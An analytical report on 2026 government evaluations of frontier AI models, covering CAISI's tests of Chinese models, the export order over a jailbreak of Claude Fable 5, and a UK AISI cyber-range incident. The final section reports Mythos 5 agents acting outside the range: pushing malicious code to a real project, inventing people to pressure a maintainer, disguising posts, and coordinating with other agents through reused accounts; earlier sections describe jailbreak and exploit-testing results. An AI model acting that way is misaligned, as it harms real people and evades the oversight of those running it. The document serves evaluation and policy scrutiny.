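CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of 10 other tasks that required it to build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but stated no malicious purpose. Its training seems to have made it better at recognising malicious wording than dangerous work. This is a hard problem for any developer, because a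 security engineer checking a repair may need the same exploit as an attacker.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure.

### The joint report on Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. NIST attributes the small selection of tests to the model's "hosting setup", but doesn't say what the setup was or who ran it.

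One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored about 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

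The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes took this as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a working security team would be a harder target.

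Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations in these tests. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards off, but ordinary customers of those models are still subject to classifiers. Kimi K3's users get roughly what the testers got, so the comparison understates how useful it would be to an ordinary criminal relative to the American models.

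The scores are also less certain than they appear. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the joint report's figure as 24.4. NIST does not explain the difference. Three points is small compared with the gap to the American models, but it is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's position on the chart of cyber ability over time is also based on ExploitBench alone, so NIST shows it with a wider margin of error than the other models.

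### Objections to the tests

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, the hijacking test or the sets of malicious requests, because CAISI keeps them private. A Chinese developer therefore has to trust that the tasks were fair. The argument for keeping tests private is that a model may score well on public tasks only because it has memorized the answers. There is some evidence that this happens. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's later model, repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to.

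The private tests do not explain the whole gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro. Opus 4.6's odds of success were about 1.3 times V4 Pro's on the public SWE-Bench Verified and about 1.9 times on the private PortBench, but the ratio was also about 1.8 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public (V4 Pro's score there was estimated from a subset of the tasks). CAISI says it committed to its suite before seeing the results, which would rule out picking tests afterwards to embarrass DeepSeek. The suite could still reflect American ideas about which skills matter.

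The choice of comparison models affected the findings on cost more than the findings on ability. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were more expensive, because one American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that passed CAISI's filters for price and performance, so CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that model alone. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, noted that the 2025 report left out xAI's Grok, a model with a record of producing misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok could well have changed a comparison of American and Chinese safeguards.

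A developer could also object that CAISI tested the wrong thing, much as American companies do when a government tests their models with the safeguards off. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that customers encounter, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services, and it acknowledges that those might give different results, especially on safeguards. The objection would be a good one if Z.ai offered its model only as a service, but Z.ai released the weights, so anyone who wants to misuse the model can run it without Z.ai's filters. According to CAISI, such users can also remove the model's remaining refusals, so its results for open-weight models show only how far someone can get by prompting alone.

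The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasts CAISI's chart of a widening gap with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that shows a roughly constant one. CAISI is more cautious in its text than in its chart, and writes only that the American lead tends to be about 8 months. CAISI does have an agenda, since its mandate includes promoting American industry, but it is hard to see in how CAISI ran the tests. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to check for mistakes. On mathematics it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. It also published findings favorable to the Chinese companies, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

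Open weights protect against bias better than CAISI's own good conduct does, because other people can test the same model. Several have done so with GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October 2026, which found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. Not everyone can run such tests, since CAISI needed data-centre processors to run GLM-5.2. But a university or a foreign government can get those processors, while neither can get the unreleased American models that CAISI also tests.

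### What the developers have said

Most of what DeepSeek and Z.ai have put on record is in benchmark results they published before CAISI's. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro conflict with CAISI's estimate of the lag. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding but scored it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI had no Z.ai results to contradict on those subjects.

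Z.ai and CAISI largely agreed about GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model description, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" and more than doubled on exploitation benchmarks, which matches the Japanese result. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai was delaying the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Z.ai had little reason to dispute that assessment because it was already advertising the model's hacking skill.

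DeepSeek did not respond to Axios about the private tests of January 2025, although when the security firm Wiz found a data exposure, DeepSeek closed it before Wiz published. Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about Irregular's report. Neither case concerned CAISI, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or the Chinese government has ever answered CAISI directly. An article in Just Security predicts that Beijing will dismiss any American restrictions as protectionism, and recommends joint assessments with allies partly for that reason. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 report makes that accusation harder to sustain, at least for that model.

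### Political claims made with the results

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the 2025 DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had measured American models' lead over DeepSeek and found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's safeguards, but it had not tested foreign AI in general and had no way to measure whether a company or country is an adversary. MeriTalk noted that CAISI's disclaimers fit poorly with Lutnick's statement. The report described its results as preliminary, said that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and did not claim that any model was better than another in general.

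Other claims go beyond the published results less obviously. A Just Security article says CAISI has found party influence deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. But CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not include any tests of political content. The same article repeats a statement by Michael Kratsios of the White House that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the American model's output. Kratsios may be right, but the joint report covers Kimi K3's capabilities and did not examine whether they came from distillation.

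The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China made the most consequential use of the findings in a joint report on 20 November 2026. The report cited NIST's description of GLM-5.3 and concluded that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. NIST's measurements support a lag shorter than six months, even allowing for the uncertainty about tasks. The Straits Times reported that NIST had put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

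The committees' foreword also relied on an unnamed American developer, evidently Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. In the company's tests, GLM-5.3 also produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's own Mythos model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stands to gain from restrictions on Chinese models, but anyone with enough computing power can check its GLM-5.3 results. They cannot check the Mythos figure in the same way, because Anthropic restricts access to that model.

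## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the two newest models from the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the American government's most drastic intervention against a frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, three days after Fable 5 had gone on sale. The immediate cause of the order was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic considered it minor, but officials considered it a threat to national security, and almost nobody else has seen the evidence. The department let a group of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

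### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic released its first Mythos model to only a few companies because it thought the model was too good at hacking for general release. On Tuesday 9 June it launched two successors that share one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software, while Fable 5 was for the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards would block certain questions, including some on cybersecurity and biology, and that a different model, Opus 4.8, would answer them instead. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the launch several times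 and the government had not objected.

By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on accounts from more than half a dozen people on the various sides, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The same day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

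The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Neither side has released call records, which would settle most of these disagreements.

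The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### How an export control became a recall

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign national access to them, whether abroad or in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order did not require Anthropic to withdraw anything, so under its terms Americans could have kept using Fable 5 that night.

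The letter had a wider effect because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices therefore needed a licence to use the model she was helping to build. Export controls ordinarily allow domestic sales to continue, but this order stopped those too, because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

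Earlier that day, officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down, so the outcome was what they had wanted. It is not known whether they chose an export control because they expected it to work as a recall. Some supporters of export controls on AI thought the order's breadth was a mistake. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it shut out British and Canadian researchers along with everyone else, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

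The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

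Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers in this way. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill to give the department power over remote access was pending in Congress, and it would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The second of Lutnick's grounds also fits poorly, because it concerns military intelligence in specific countries and he applied it to every foreigner. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

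### What Amazon found

Amazon's report is not public. Descriptions of it come from Anthropic, unnamed officials and Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but the researchers then got related work from it by another route that took several manual steps. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

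Anthropic had first made its case on the night of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws few, minor, previously known and simple enough for other public models to find without any bypass. It did not mention the exploit code. "Previously known" also doesn't quite match Moussouris's account of planted flaws. This matters somewhat because a model may have seen a catalogued flaw in training but has to discover a planted one.

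Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The complaint is partly fair, because a company facing criminal penalties should get the reasons in writing. But Anthropic already knew about the finding, because it had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

By 30 June the company had tested other models on the same material. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. These are the company's own results, and it published no transcripts or success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the other models succeeded as easily as Fable 5 or only after many tries. The results are still plausible, because the flaws were mostly of a kind that security staff look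 for every day, and an official with access to the report could easily have said so if a rival model had been unable to find them.

If the comparison holds, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift, but the safeguard's failure could still matter. Haiku 4.5 can do the hardest task in Amazon's report, so the report cannot establish whether the same technique would also have unlocked work that only a Mythos-class model can do. Finding out would require testing the technique on much harder targets. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, which is true of what Amazon did with it, but Anthropic's account describes no tests on harder targets. Administration officials told Fox Business the opposite, that the technique unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, but nobody has published evidence for that claim either.

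### The government's case

Lutnick gave no factual basis for the restrictions in his letter. He did warn that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which summarises Reuters' copy of the letter. The rest of the government's case comes from officials who spoke to reporters, nearly all of them anonymously.

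Officials said first that the jailbreak was real and dangerous. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico article by Cai and Haslett (2026), describes a series of tense calls that Friday between Amodei and officials. According to IAPP's account of Politico's reporting, Amodei's arguments did not persuade the officials, who felt that they had "proof" in Amazon's findings.

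Another argument for the order would hold even if this jailbreak was trivial. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to an official, the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. When a model can find flaws faster than defenders can repair them, a delay gives the defenders time. Anthropic had itself predicted that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. This argument is the most persuasive part of the government's case, but it is a reason not to launch Fable 5 at all, and officials who knew the launch date apparently did not raise it beforehand.

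Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release any new model, because every model has narrow jailbreaks. An official replied, in effect, that the standard covered only models at the level of Mythos or above, which excluded the others on the market. This answered the objection at least in part, because existing products would not have been affected. But the standard would still have applied to every developer's next flagship, which was Anthropic's concern.

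Officials were also concerned about who was already using Mythos. One person told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with it and that it blocks access from inside China, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. The story about a South Korean telecommunications company is firmer. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, the Korean company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it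 quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the company, denied any link with China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Finally, officials blamed Anthropic's attitude, citing "recklessness" and a "lack of seriousness". One source told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the 2 June executive order, which set up voluntary cooperation before releases. Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything and had nothing specific to fix. A company's attitude can be relevant to whether its repairs should be trusted, but it is much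 weaker evidence of how dangerous a jailbreak is.

The form of the order fits a concern about foreign access better than a concern about the jailbreak. An American criminal could use a jailbroken Fable 5 as well as a foreign one could, yet the order on its face left Americans free to use the model. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available to chosen partners. But officials may simply have used the strongest tool the Commerce Department had. There could also have been several motives, varying from one official to another.

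Much of the evidence that would settle the dispute remains secret: Amazon's report, the grounds for suspecting Chinese access, and the names and findings of the five other companies. The unnamed sources disagree about what those companies did. Axios reported that they called officials, while Fox Business reported that they found the jailbreak along with Amazon. The government's case would be considerably stronger if the five companies had each found the jailbreak independently, because that would mean it was easy to find, but not if they were only passing on the same news.

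### Who was in a position to judge

Amazon knew the most about the finding and had an unusual mix of interests. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money by damaging the company, so Jassy is unlikely to have invented or inflated the problem for commercial advantage. Amazon is also a large cloud provider with public-sector customers, and it was one of the first Glasswing partners. It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. According to Financial Express, Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, whereas Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy brought it up on a call about another matter. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It has never said publicly that it thought the finding justified a shutdown, and Jassy's remark that every leading model worried him suggests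 he may not have had an order against one company in mind.

Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that its behaviour did not justify an export control. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason for some caution, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order she was criticising. Her views on export controls are long-standing, and she spent years on the American expert group that renegotiated an international agreement on arms and technology exports after its 2013 controls on "intrusion software" accidentally covered defensive security work. Her account of what the researchers did is probably reliable, but her view that export controls do nothing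 to slow attackers is a policy judgement, and reading the report gave her no special authority on it.

Many of her colleagues agreed with her without having read it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. It had over 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later more than 100. They included Paul Vixie, a prominent computer scientist, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. According to SC Media, they argued that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", that the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and an open-source Chinese Kimi model could do similar work.

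The signatories knew what rival models can do, because many of them use those models professionally, so the number who signed is some evidence on that subject. It is very little evidence about the contents of Amazon's report, since Moussouris wrote at the time that her fellow signatories hadn't yet seen it. Most security professionals also want the best tools for themselves. That doesn't make them wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be.

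The two government institutes could have judged best, since they had access to the model and no stake in its sales. Anthropic says that before the launch, the American government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and that none found a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop put the testing at 1,000 hours. We can't tell from either figure how much of the testing the governments did or how many narrow jailbreaks the testers found. The testers' result is compatible with what Amazon found a few days later, so both could have done their jobs properly.

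CAISI tested the safeguards again before the order ended. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers examined both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the same safeguards whose failure had prompted the head of the department to act. But the only source for this verdict is Anthropic, which benefits from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the verdict but also cites Anthropic. CAISI published no numbers, and it had reportedly been told to stop publishing assessments only days before the order. The verdict also doesn't settle the question at issue in June, because safeguards can be strong in general and still miss something.

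### The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon

The administration had fallen out with Anthropic well before Fable 5. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, Herrera and Nolan report, the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. White House adviser David Sacks had earlier accused the company of scaring people about AI to get regulations that suited it.

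Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had weakened other export controls while being openly hostile to Anthropic, and that this raised serious questions about whether its concerns were objective. The sequence looks bad because, within months, the government had declared Anthropic's products too dangerous first for its own use and then for foreigners, each time with a measure it had never used that way before.

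Sacks rejected any connection, according to Fortune (2026). His denial alone is not conclusive, but some of the events support it. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had good reason to want Anthropic to prosper, and officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they issued an order. Reuters reported that the earlier dispute had been easing in parts of the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI had to wait even though it was on good terms with the White House. However, the government only made a request of OpenAI, before its launch, whereas it gave Anthropic a legal order with penalties after Fable 5 had launched.

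On this evidence, it would be a mistake to call the order revenge, though the quarrel could still have influenced it. Officials had to decide on a Friday afternoon whether to believe the company's claim that the jailbreak was minor. They had spent months fighting with the company, and the Korean affair had recently annoyed the security agencies, so they may well have given it less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a friendlier one. No source has given an inside account of such reasoning.

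### The settlement and the new classifier

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, but no developer knows how to build such guardrails. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging future jailbreaks.

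Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government's priority was to let defenders repair their systems before the public got the model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that neither model needed a licence any longer.

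In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. If that figure is right, officials who first asked for unbreakable guardrails accepted a filter that nearly always stops one known method.

If exactly 1 percent of attempts get past the filter, independently of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. "Over 99 percent" could also mean 99.9, so the table gives both:

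| Attempts | 1 in 100 gets through | 1 in 1,000 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks a request will usually block the same request, and close copies of it, the next time. In the extreme case, the result depends only on which piece of software the attacker submits, and one piece in a hundred always gets through. An attacker who wants to break into one particular program then has a 1 percent chance no matter how often he tries. If any program will do, he has a 63 percent chance after trying 100 different ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal and changes his approach could succeed more often than the table shows. But Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut them down, and it may well notice an attacker long before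 the hundredth blocked request.

Anthropic also says that in the small fraction of cases where a prompt gets past the filter and the model responds, its answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If the company's comparison is right, even a full answer would contain only what Haiku 4.5 could supply. The 99 percent figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic has given no such figure for techniques that nobody has reported yet, which a competent attacker would look for.

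Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because nearly everyone who asks for help with code is honest. If 100 of a million such requests were malicious, a filter that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would block 9,999 honest requests.

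A user whose request is blocked gets a notice, and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so unless it refuses, the new classifier does little to stop an attacker who only wants flaws of that kind. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution in case the same technique works on harder targets.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse at defence, and the false alarms partly support this. In July she went further in a second article for Luta Security and argued that self-limiting models are more dangerous than models without guardrails, because attackers can switch to foreign and open-weight systems while defenders lose their best tools. Her argument is convincing for routine bugs, but less so for attacks that only the strongest models can carry out, because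 attackers don't yet have an equally good substitute and even a few months' delay is useful.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It did not say whether these promises were conditions for lifting the order. Some of them continue work it was already doing with CAISI.

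### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Much of the trouble in June came from the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's own scheme distinguishes requests that are probably benign, requests that are ambiguous, such as a search for vulnerabilities, and requests that are plainly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block all the ambiguous requests and many of the benign ones as a safety margin. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it gets no further than this margin, or only a little way into the ambiguous requests, and it put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in that group. Officials who saw a model do something its maker had promised it would refuse had no reason to share that view. To them the safeguard had failed, and they could not tell from the failure alone how much else might get through.

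On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria. Amazon's finding can be set against them, as far as the public accounts allow:

| Criterion | A high score means | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives help far beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
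| Breadth | One technique works for many offensive tasks | Several flaws, but a single kind of work |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill or effort | Moussouris describes several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Others can easily find or obtain the technique | High, if six companies really found it |

Anthropic's outline gives no formula for combining the scores, and the result depends on the method used. If the finding scored 0, 1, 1 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, adding the scores would give 5 out of 12, which sounds like a moderate problem. Multiplying them would give 0, which seems closer to common sense here because a jailbreak that gives no new help is harmless however many people know about it. But that result depends entirely on the judgement that the gain was zero, which was in dispute in June.

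Anthropic promised more details soon, invited other developers to join, and opened a programme through which researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5. The outline of 30 June seems to be the only public version of the scale. In it, Anthropic commits to starting preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. A government will usually want to act earlier than that. The outline also leaves open who would assign the scores when a developer and a government disagree.

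## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Mythos 5 attacked real people without being asked to during a British government test, less than four weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its order on the model. UK AISI had set Mythos 5 and six other models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and in some runs the models looked for a way to finish it on the public internet. The institute published an account a week after it noticed the behaviour, so outsiders could read the government's evidence, which they never could with Fable 5. The developers accepted the facts but questioned what they showed about the models their customers use. The institute and Anthropic later gave different explanations for the behaviour of newer models.

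### What happened in July

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute made 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026 to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one. Each agent had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a "flag", a protected piece of data (OpenAI, 2026). The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

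In ten of the runs, an agent acted against people or services outside the range. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious incident was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. A Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had looked up the project's maintainers, and it invented several people to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run them. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

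One agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. OpenAI says Sol, too, used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. Sol also exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, but the setup did not work.

### How much 122 runs can show

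Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent. But the 8 percent rate pools seven models and mostly reflects how many runs each model had. If the institute had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been much higher.

The count of actions is a poor basis for comparing the models. It doesn't allow for the number of runs, and the unit is loose. Sol's first "action", as OpenAI describes it, included reusing the token, trying to get around account and request limits, and registering with several outside services. Another analyst could have counted three actions there. Runs are a better unit, and AISI gives enough numbers to work out the rates for two of the models:

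| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, a result as uneven as the 9 to 1 split against Mythos 5 would occur about 2 percent of the time. Mythos 5 was therefore probably worse in this test, though how much worse is unknown.

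The institute recorded no attacks in 44 runs of the other five models, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the institute did not name the models, and the institute's report does not give the number of runs for each. If each had about nine runs, a model as likely to attack as Mythos 5 would still have about a one in eight chance of recording no attacks. With only three runs, the chance would be about one in two.

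The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Agents picked up what earlier agents had left behind, and Sol might have done less in its one bad run if it had not found the token. The misconfigured instructions affected only some of the runs, and may have affected some models more than others. Most of the serious conduct came from one run in 43, a rate of about 2 percent with an interval from nearly zero to 12 percent. This is enough evidence to establish that Mythos 5 can behave this way unprompted, but far too little to estimate how often it would.

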